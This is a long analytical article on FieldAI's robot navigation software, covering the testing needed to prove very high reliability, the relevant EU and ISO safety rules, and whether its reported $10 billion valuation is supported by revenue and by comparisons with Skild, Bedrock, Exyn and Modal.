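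Agha discussed errors in a 2025 interview with A3, an automation trade association, when customers had been using the systems for 18 months. Agha compared the models' built-in caution to training wheels that let a robot enter unknown places without serious safety concerns, and said that data from real sites mainly improves speed and performance. That would make sense if the caution already kept robots safe, but customers need evidence that it does. The article describes such systems as always prone to certain errors but includes no error rate.

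### Taking pictures and moving things

Nearly all the published results concern robots that walk, look and record. Mistakes in this work, such as a blurred photograph, do little harm, and if Spot misses a room, it can go back the next night. Boston Dynamics presents overnight operation as a benefit because the site team gets fresh data each morning. Using robots mainly at night is sensible because they meet fewer people, but it also means that a clean record might be weak evidence of how they behave beside a busy crew.

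Physical work is harder because a robot carrying plasterboard has a different balance and blocks part of its own view. It also has to touch things, so its software can't treat every contact as an error. A dropped load can injure someone even if the robot stays on its planned route. Cen includes moving and handling objects among the tasks of FieldAI's robots, and the DPR article mentions moving materials as a further use, but neither gives figures for loads moved or dropped. When FieldAI raised money in 2025, it listed manipulation among the areas it was still developing.

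FieldAI's software can evidently guide a walking robot around real building sites often enough to be useful for documentation. For carrying and handling, FieldAI's publications only state that the robots do it, and success at documentation doesn't show that they do it reliably.

### How many clean trials 99.999% would take

Agha argues that industrial robots need reliability closer to 99.999%. This is a goal, and FieldAI has not published a measurement to compare with it. Simple statistics can show how much testing such a measurement would need.

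Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without any failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which so clean a record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / n when n is large

To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails no more than once in 100,000 trials, engineers would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. The multiplier is 3 because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If one failure occurs, they need about 474,000 trials in total to show the same thing.

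| Record without any failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Reliability shown |
|---|---|---|
| 8 courses, as in FieldAI's RACER claim | 31% | 69% |
| 30 runs | 9.5% | 90.5% |
| 500 missions | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 300,000 trials | 0.001% | 99.999% |

If "several hundred" means 500 and every mission succeeded, FieldAI would have shown a reliability of about 99.4%, though the real figure could be much higher. A robot that fails once in 1,000 missions would still have a 61% chance of completing 500 in a row, compared with 99.5% for one that fails once in 100,000. So 500 successful missions barely help to distinguish a robot that meets Agha's target from one that fails a hundred times as often.

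The result also depends on what the engineers count as a trial. Counting every planning decision would overstate the evidence, because the robot is looking at almost the same ground each time, so successive decisions are far from independent. At 20 decisions a second, one robot makes 300,000 in just over four hours, and an afternoon without trouble would appear to prove 99.999% reliability.

Measuring reliability per hour is more demanding. A fleet of 200 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need nine months to collect 300,000 hours. Measuring it per mission would take even longer if each mission lasted several hours, and a robot has far more chances to fail in an eight-hour mission than in a 15-minute one. A reliability percentage is therefore close to meaningless without a unit, and Cen's account of Agha's target doesn't specify the unit.

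The number of different sites matters most here. A robot that completes 1,000 walks around one building has been tested on only one set of stairs, floors and lighting conditions, even if the building changes during construction. To predict how the software will do at the next customer's site, engineers should treat each new site as one trial. Thirty new sites without a serious failure would show only that fewer than about one site in ten would cause one. Three hundred would lower that limit to about one in a hundred. FieldAI's claim of hundreds of environments could be valuable evidence if the company published what happened at each of them in, say, the first week.

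If FieldAI's robots share new skills overnight, as Agha intends, 300,000 hours of operation are spread over hundreds of software versions. Engineers can't simply add those hours together to judge the newest version, because it may have a fault that none of the earlier ones had. They can carry over some confidence from one version to the next, especially if a change is small and they replay old recordings through the new software to look for mistakes.

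The company would also have to define failure. A robot that stops in front of a puddle and calls for help has failed to finish its job, but that is much less serious than walking into the puddle and falling on someone. FieldAI's software can reduce one kind of failure at the expense of the other, since a more cautious CVaR setting makes the robot treat more of the ground as too risky to cross. A robot could therefore have a very low accident rate because it stops constantly, or a high completion rate because it takes chances. A useful report would give accidents, falls, requests for help and unfinished missions separately, all per hour and per new site.

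Customers can reasonably buy the software before it has completed 300,000 clean missions. Photographing an empty corridor doesn't require 99.999% reliability, and customers can limit the damage from errors by keeping people away from the robots or running them at night. That standard matters more as FieldAI moves heavier robots into crowded areas, where a single error can do more damage.

### Safety rules for robots near people

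Safety engineers usually demonstrate such low failure rates by calculation rather than by counting accidents. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for machinery control systems, grades individual safety functions, such as stopping when a person comes too close. A common grade for serious hazards, performance level d, requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. Demonstrating this from operating records alone would take about three million hours without a dangerous failure, or seven and a half years for the fleet of 200 robots. Manufacturers calculate the rate from the known failure rates of simple parts. They also duplicate the important parts and add circuits that detect faults.

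Agha's target is also ambiguous about how many failures would be dangerous. If 99.999% means one failure per 100,000 hours and every failure is dangerous, the target is at least ten times too lax for performance level d. If most failures are harmless stops, it might be stricter than necessary. The method also suits a laser scanner that cuts the power much better than it suits a neural network, which can misjudge the ground even when every part of the computer is working perfectly.

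An industrial arm normally responds to an emergency by stopping and cutting power, but a legged robot that loses power on a staircase may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, received a major revision in 2025 but deals mostly with factory arms. A separate standard for robots that must keep their balance, ISO 25785-1, has been in preparation. In the meantime, manufacturers have to argue from more general standards that a crouch or a controlled sit is a safe way to stop.

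The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It requires self-driving machines either to work in an enclosed area or to detect people and obstacles around them. Where the risks call for it, a supervisor must be able to receive information from the machine and stop it remotely. If a machine's behaviour can evolve through learning, it must stay within its defined task and movement space and record data about its safety-related decisions. An outside body must assess safety components that use this kind of machine learning.

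These rules don't fit FieldAI's add-on unit well. Boston Dynamics assesses Spot running Boston Dynamics' own navigation software, which FieldAI replaces. Anyone who changes a finished machine in a way that the manufacturer did not plan for and that creates new risks can become legally responsible as the manufacturer. The partnership between the two companies should help, because they can agree in advance on what the unit may change. It would be harder to do the same for every robot in a mixed fleet.

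The EU's AI Act may add further duties. Cen writes that it classifies many AI systems in industrial machinery as "high-risk" and requires them to meet standards of reliability and transparency before deployment. Those duties did not yet apply to machinery in early December 2026. The act as passed in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027 for AI that performs a safety function in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that could last until August 2028, and lawmakers also debated leaving machinery to its own regulation. Companies planning to sell robots in Europe would need to check the final text before relying on either date. The United States requires no comparable approval before sale, although employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards.

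Cen expects such rules to favour FieldAI, arguing that a robot that models its own uncertainty is easier to certify and insure. This is partly right. A record showing that the robot turned back because it estimated a 4% risk of falling, above its 1% limit, is much easier for an inspector to follow than a list of motor commands. The customer can also set an explicit limit and write it into a contract.

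The more FieldAI relies on learned risk estimates to protect people, the more likely those estimates are to count as a safety component that needs outside assessment. FieldAI could avoid much of that assessment by fitting a conventional scanner that stops the robot near people, regardless of what the main software calculates. The risk estimates would then mostly prevent falls and wasted trips. This design would be sound, but it would weaken the claim that uncertainty-aware software is what makes the robots safe.

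Explicit risk estimates also let engineers check calibration without waiting for rare accidents. If FieldAI's software gives each of 10,000 crossings a 1% risk of a slip, engineers should see about 100 slips. If they see 300, the company can correct the estimates before anyone gets hurt. The check is less informative for risks near one in 100,000, because even a large fleet sees few such events. FieldAI could run the check with data its robots may already collect, and publish separate results for sites that were new to the software.

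## Whether the business supports a $10 billion price

FieldAI's sales also offer some evidence about its software, because customers who have tried the robots decide whether to keep paying for them. Business Insider's unnamed source put the company's combined revenue and customer contracts at more than $135 million, up from more than $100 million in June 2026. Stanciuc reports more than 30 customers. According to 凤凰网, that count comes from the earlier Business Insider story that gave the lower total, so FieldAI may have more customers now.

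With 30 customers, $135 million would average $4.5 million each. That fits Agha's 2025 statement that customers had seen enough benefit to expand their agreements into "multimillion-dollar contracts". But if two equally large customers accounted for half the total, losing either would remove about $34 million, roughly what FieldAI added between June and October.

### What the $135 million includes

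FieldAI's reported measure adds money already earned to money customers have signed up to pay. A company recognises revenue when it delivers what the customer bought. The value of a signed contract also includes work the company has yet to do. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, usually from one month or quarter, scaled up to a full year.

Suppose a builder signs a three-year contract worth $3 million, and FieldAI starts work at once and earns the same amount every month. Six months later, the measures differ by a factor of six:

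| Measure | Amount after six months |
|---|---|
| Recognised revenue | $0.5 million |
| Run-rate revenue | $1.0 million |
| Contracted work still to come | $2.5 million |
| Revenue and contracts combined | $3.0 million |

The combined figure was already $3 million on the day of signing, before FieldAI had earned anything. As the company works through the contract, money moves from one part of the figure to the other, and the total stays the same. If FieldAI counts this way, the $35 million it has added since June came from new or extended contracts and doesn't show that the company is earning more each month.

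Signing $35 million of business in about four months is a pace of $105 million a year. With three-year contracts, a year of signings at that pace would add only about $35 million to annual revenue, not $105 million. That would still be good growth for a company founded in 2023.

FieldAI has not published the split between revenue and contracts, or how long the contracts last. The effect on the price is large:

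| If customers pay the $135 million over | Annual revenue | $10 billion as a multiple of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $135 million | 74 |
| 3 years | $45 million | 222 |
| 5 years | $27 million | 370 |

Even these revenue figures could be too high. FieldAI may have earned some of the $135 million in 2024 or 2025, and customers won't pay that money again. Some contracts may let customers cancel after a trial or delay payment until the robots arrive. But the total presumably leaves out renewals, which could be worth more than the first contracts if the robots do well.

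### How FieldAI charges

Sacra says customers pay an initial fee for fitting the hardware and a recurring software licence. Cen gives a similar account but attributes the details to an unverified report. Neither gives prices.

A licence that customers renew every year is worth several times its annual price, but they pay an installation fee only once. The fee can also inflate run-rate revenue. If FieldAI collected a $100,000 fee in one month and multiplied that month's revenue by 12, the fee would add $1.2 million to the annual figure.

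Investors pay high prices for software companies partly because one more copy of a program costs almost nothing to supply. FieldAI has to provide a sensor and computer unit for each robot, install it and keep it working. Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer pays $50,000 a year per robot. If serving each robot costs $10,000, as it might for software alone, FieldAI keeps $40,000. If the unit and visits by technicians add another $20,000, FieldAI keeps $20,000, and each dollar of sales is worth about half as much to an investor. Sacra adds that the unit could become obsolete as robot makers build in standard navigation.

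FieldAI is still small enough that staff probably cost more than hardware. Cen's profile lists 257 employees in October 2026. If pay, benefits and office costs come to $300,000 per employee, the total would be about $77 million a year. That would exceed annual revenue if the contracts last three years, so FieldAI is probably losing money. The reported $700 million would cover those costs for about nine years, which suggests the company plans to expand much faster.

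### Who buys

Agha said in 2025 that FieldAI's customers included some of the largest builders in Japan and the United States, each of which might have hundreds of sites and could eventually use thousands of robots. If so, FieldAI could grow a great deal without finding many new customers. Cen expects FieldAI to start with small contracts and extend them, partly because purchasing decisions in these industries are slow.

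A data centre's builder and its operator could each hire a robot, but for different work. The builder needs progress photographs only until the building is finished, so keeping the robot in use after that requires another project. The operator could use a robot for inspections throughout the building's life. An operator's contract is therefore more likely to bring in steady revenue, but the layout changes less once the building is finished, so the operator has less need for software designed for unfamiliar ground. FieldAI has not disclosed how much of its data-centre business comes from builders and how much from operators.

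FieldAI sells to defence customers through a separate division, FieldAI Federal. An unsigned Robotics Press profile, which wrongly dates FieldAI's founding to 2016, lists a partnership between that division and Detroit Defense in September 2025, and another between FieldAI and the security company Certis in February 2026. Partnerships like these are not sales, though they can lead to them.

The maximum value of a US federal contract can be far more than the agency has committed to spend, and the government can usually end the contract early for its own convenience. If FieldAI's $135 million includes the maximum value of such contracts, the company may never collect a large part of it.

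### The price as a multiple of sales

At $10 billion, investors would pay about 74 times FieldAI's combined revenue and contracts. The closest comparison is Skild, which reached $100 million of recurring run-rate revenue ten months after its first commercial deployment, according to *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain* (Popa, 2026). Skild's January valuation of $14 billion is 140 times that revenue.

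FieldAI looks cheaper here only because its multiple is based on total contract value rather than annual revenue. If its contracts last three years on average, its valuation is 222 times annual revenue. Skild's multiple of 140 also needs correcting, because it divides a January valuation by September sales. Popa puts Skild's 2025 revenue at around $30 million, so investors in January valued the company at more than 460 times the previous year's revenue. They were betting on growth, and sales then grew quickly.

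Skild's own figure of $100 million a year is hard to interpret. Its software runs on hundreds of robots at more than 60 companies. Even at 999 robots, that is over $100,000 per robot each year, about the price of a new Spot robot. The robots may do very valuable work, or the total may include other income, perhaps from the warehouse business Skild bought in April.

Exyn Technologies, whose software maps mines and other places without satellite signals, is at the other end. Of the listed companies in these comparisons, its work is closest to FieldAI's. According to Cen, Exyn went public in May 2026 at a market value of $44.3 million. Its 2025 revenue was $5.8 million, so investors valued it at about eight times sales. At that multiple, even $135 million of annual revenue would make FieldAI worth only about $1 billion.

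| Company | Valuation | Sales measure | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| FieldAI | $10 billion, October 2026 (term sheet) | $135 million in revenue and contracts | 74 |
| Skild AI | $14 billion, January 2026 | $100 million run-rate, September 2026 | 140 |
| Modal | $15.75 billion, October 2026 | Over $1 billion run-rate, October 2026 | Under 16 |
| Exyn | $44.3 million, May 2026 | $5.8 million revenue, 2025 | 8 |

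Exyn is a poor guide to FieldAI's price, though. Its revenue grew by only 4.4% in 2025 and it lost $12.2 million, so a buyer would expect little from it soon. It also sells a narrower service, taking measurements and returning a map. Exyn's shares trade on a stock market where any shareholder can sell, while FieldAI negotiates its price with a few investors, who get shares with extra rights.

Modal, a cloud-computing company for AI developers, shows what investors pay for fast growth once sales are large. Stanciuc (2026), in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*, reports that Modal's valuation more than tripled in five months. The new valuation was still below 16 times run-rate revenue.

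One question in *FieldAI Was Reported to Be Raising $700 Million* is how much of the price reflects contracted revenue and how much is "option value", the chance that FieldAI becomes something far bigger. Modal's multiple of about 16 times sales helps to answer it. At that multiple, FieldAI would be worth $2.1 billion with $135 million of annual revenue, or about $700 million with $45 million. Between 79% and 93% of the $10 billion price is therefore for growth that has not happened yet. The article still describes FieldAI as better supported by sales than many recent investments of this kind, which is fair given how some of its rivals compare.

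### What investors pay for other robot companies

Physical Intelligence is the clearest example. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the company has no revenue and wants to raise at least $1 billion at nearly double its last valuation. So the valuation of about $11 billion that journalists compared with FieldAI's in early October was out of date within the month.

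| Company | Main product | Valuation | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FieldAI | Software | $10 billion | October 2026 | Term sheet reported |
| Physical Intelligence | Software | $11.5 billion | Earlier in 2026 | Closed |
| Physical Intelligence | Software | About $20 billion | October 2026 | In talks |
| Skild AI | Software | $14 billion | January 2026 | Closed |
| Figure | Humanoid robots | $39 billion | September 2025 | Closed |
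| Bedrock Robotics | Add-on system for diggers | $4.1 billion | October 2026 | Closed |
| NEURA | Robots | About $7 billion | June 2026 | Announced, for up to $1.4 billion |
| Genesis AI | Software | About $3 billion | July 2026 | Fundraising reported |

Bedrock is the most useful comparison for FieldAI's construction business. Dina gives Bedrock's valuation after the new money, as 凤凰网 does for FieldAI's. Investors valued Bedrock at $1.75 billion in February and $4.1 billion in October, by which time its excavators were doing paid work. FieldAI's reported valuation is about two and a half times Bedrock's October valuation. To justify the gap, FieldAI would need either much higher sales than Bedrock, whose revenue is not public, or a good chance of succeeding in several industries.

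These companies share several investors, so their valuations are not independent evidence of what robot software is worth. Bezos's investment firm has backed FieldAI, Skild and Physical Intelligence. Nvidia has invested in FieldAI, Skild, Bedrock and NEURA. CapitalG, Alphabet's growth fund, has backed Physical Intelligence and Bedrock. An investor that owns shares in one of these companies benefits when a high price for another makes the value of its own holding look reasonable. If investors lost confidence in the group, all the prices could fall together, so a high price for Skild gives FieldAI's investors little protection.

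Private investment in robotics and physical AI rose from $13.7 billion in 2024 to $27.7 billion in 2025, according to figures Cen cites from PitchBook, a data company. Because 2026 isn't over, its total can only be given as a minimum. Skild raised $1.4 billion, NEURA up to $1.4 billion and Bedrock $870 million over two rounds. *Generalist AI raises $400M at $2B valuation* (Dotson, 2026) covers another developer of general robot models, and Stanciuc reports $152 million for the London robot maker Humanoid.

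Those five companies raised up to $4.2 billion. Physical Intelligence would bring the total to about $5.2 billion if it received the $1 billion it was seeking in March. The six companies, which don't include FieldAI, would then have raised nearly a fifth as much as the whole industry did in 2025. So much money makes it easier for FieldAI to get a high price, and for its competitors to hire engineers and offer customers discounts.

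### The case for paying $10 billion

Supporters of the price point to growth. In June 2026, Agha said FieldAI's business had grown very fast over the previous few months, 凤凰网 reports. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, described the industry in September as moving "from an era of demos to an era of deployments". Both men sell robot software and have an interest in promoting demand for it, but Skild's number of customers rose from eight to more than 60 during 2026. Industrial companies are evidently willing to buy robot software from an outside supplier.

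The potential market is also large. Cen cites forecasts that sales of robot autonomy software will grow from $24.3 billion in 2025 to $185 billion in 2035. Within that, sales of general AI models for robots would grow from $4.4 billion to $23.1 billion by 2030. Labor shortages give employers a reason to buy. In mining, 71% of employers report difficulty hiring, and construction needed an estimated 2.2 million extra workers between 2024 and 2026. But robots that only photograph a site won't fill many of those jobs, so this argument depends on FieldAI moving into physical work.

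Figures for particular markets are smaller. Sacra estimates that mining companies could spend $3 billion to $4 billion a year on navigation without satellites by 2030, and says the US Department of Defense has allocated $1.3 billion to autonomous ground systems. Both amounts cover all suppliers.

Few people have made robots work in places like mines and collapsed buildings, and FieldAI has hired from DeepMind, Tesla, Nvidia and Boston Dynamics. At $10 billion, investors would be paying about $39 million per employee. Genesis AI's reported price is even higher per employee, at about $50 million for each of its roughly 60 staff. Intel Capital, which owns shares in FieldAI, argues that robot bodies are now mature enough for better software to be the next challenge. If that is right, experienced software teams may be the scarcest part of the business. But valuing a team so highly is risky because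 its members can leave.

FieldAI's position also has some support from a rival, Physical Intelligence. When that company opened its models to outside developers in October 2026, it acknowledged in its launch post that robotic construction "requires an entire company", as do surgery and warehouse automation. If so, a general model would still leave room for a specialist that knows how to install robots and train site staff. FieldAI could be that specialist, although its $10 billion valuation depends on it becoming more than an installer for a single industry.

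### The case against

Saman Farid, chief executive of Formic, which rents robots to factories, said in October 2026 that making a robot capable and making it productive are "two very different challenges" (Dina, 2026, *Formic raises $50M to move factory robots beyond single tasks*). The distinction bears directly on the $10 billion price because a robot is productive only if its work is worth more than it costs, and a capable robot can fail that test.

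By a rough calculation, FieldAI could charge perhaps only $21,000 a year per robot for site photography. The manager at Turner Construction said each Spot mission saved four to five hours of labour. If an hour costs $60 and the robot does one mission on each of 250 working days, it saves about $67,500 a year. A basic Spot costs about $100,000, or $25,000 a year over an assumed four-year life, which leaves $42,500. A builder who paid all of that for software would gain nothing from owning the robot, but one who paid about half would still have a reason to buy.

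More missions a day would raise the saving, but only if the builder needs the extra pictures. Work that prevents accidents or replaces a whole shift would be worth much more. FieldAI's valuation therefore depends heavily on carrying and handling jobs, for which it has published the least evidence.

Skild co-founder Abhinav Gupta believes the breakthrough in robot software is real but expects it to arrive one deployment at a time, according to Tutova (2026) in *The "GPT moment" for robots is already here*. ChatGPT could reach new users through a web browser, whereas FieldAI needs robots, add-on units and people to install them, and each construction company has its own safety rules and purchasing department. Even if the software needs no retraining for a new site, FieldAI's sales can't grow as fast as an app's.

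An investor who pays 74 times FieldAI's combined revenue and contracts is depending on sales many years away. Those are the sales FieldAI is most likely to lose if robot makers eventually replace outside software with their own, as Cen fears.

### Why $10 billion overstates the company's worth

The $10 billion figure prices every share the same as the newest ones, which can greatly overstate what a company is worth. *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, a 2020 study by the finance researchers Will Gornall and Ilya Strebulaev, used the share terms in legal filings to estimate the value of each class of share at 135 American private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion. By its estimates, the reported valuations were 48% too high on average, and 14 were more than double the companies' actual value. Almost half of the companies were worth less than $1 billion after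 the correction.

The gap comes from preferred shares, which carry rights that ordinary shares lack. Some investors in the study had the right to be paid first if the company was sold. Others were guaranteed a return if it went public.

For example, suppose the new investors in FieldAI's reported deal have the right to take back their $700 million before anyone else is paid, and the company is equally likely to sell for $10 billion or $5 billion. For simplicity, ignore the time until the sale.

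| | Sale at $10 billion | Sale at $5 billion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New investors receive, per share | $184 | $184 | $184 |
| Other shareholders receive, per share | $184 | $85 | $134 |
| Value of the whole company | $10 billion | $5 billion | $7.5 billion |

The new investors get their money back either way, so $184 is a fair price for each of their shares. Multiplying that price by all 54.4 million shares gives the $10 billion headline valuation. But the company is worth only $7.5 billion on average, so the headline valuation is a third too high, even though nobody has lied or made a mistake.

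If FieldAI's valuation were overstated by the study's average of 48%, the company would be worth about $6.8 billion, or 50 times its combined revenue and contracts. The true correction could be much smaller. FieldAI's earlier preferred shares gave buyers only the right to reclaim what they paid, which matters little if the company keeps growing. Preferred shares usually become ordinary shares when a company lists on a stock market, unless investors negotiated better terms.

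### The revenue FieldAI would need by 2031

The price makes sense if FieldAI's sales grow enough for the new investors to earn a return that matches their risk. The calculation needs only a few assumptions:

required revenue = valuation × (1 + annual return)⁵ / (share of the company kept × sales multiple)

Suppose the investors want a return of 30% a year for five years if FieldAI succeeds. The target is high because it has to make up for failures. If FieldAI had a 54% chance of reaching it and otherwise became worthless, the average return would be about 15% a year. Suppose also that FieldAI issues more shares to later investors and staff, leaving today's shareholders with 80% of the company, and that buyers in 2031 pay ten times annual revenue, a multiple between Exyn's and Modal's.

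At 30% a year, $10 billion has to become $37.1 billion. Because of the new shares, the whole company has to be worth $46.4 billion. At ten times sales, that takes annual revenue of about $4.6 billion. Other assumptions change the result a good deal:

| Multiple of sales in 2031 | Revenue needed for a 20% annual return | Revenue needed for a 30% annual return |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
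| 10 | $3.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| 16 | $1.9 billion | $2.9 billion |

If FieldAI now has $45 million in annual sales, it must grow by about 150% a year for five years to reach $4.6 billion. If it already has the full $135 million, it must double every year. Venture investors sometimes describe an outstanding software company as one that triples its sales twice and then doubles them three times. From $45 million, that would take FieldAI to $3.2 billion, enough for a 20% annual return if the company is valued at ten times sales, but not for 30%. Companies that grow this fast usually start from a few million dollars in sales, when tripling is easier.

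Shield AI, which makes military drones and the software that flies them, is a more established company to compare with FieldAI. Fortune (2025) reports that Shield AI's chief executive, Gary Steele, planned to raise revenue from about $300 million in 2025 to $1 billion in 2028. Steele spoke of 70% to 100% annual growth, though reaching that target would require only about 49% a year. FieldAI would have to grow faster than that for longer, starting from lower sales.

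The required number of robots is just as hard to reach. Even at $42,500 a year, the most a builder could sensibly pay in the photography example, it would take about 109,000 robots to bring in $4.6 billion a year. At half that price, it would take about 218,000. If each robot cost as much as a basic Spot, customers would spend nearly $11 billion on the smaller fleet. Cheaper robots would help, as would using heavy machines that customers already own and doing work valuable enough to support a higher licence fee.

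Investors can see before 2031 whether FieldAI is on course. On the path from $45 million to $4.6 billion, its annual revenue would be about $114 million in late 2027 and $287 million in late 2028. These figures cover only revenue earned in a year, so even a large rise in FieldAI's combined total of revenue and contracts would not be enough to show that it had reached them.
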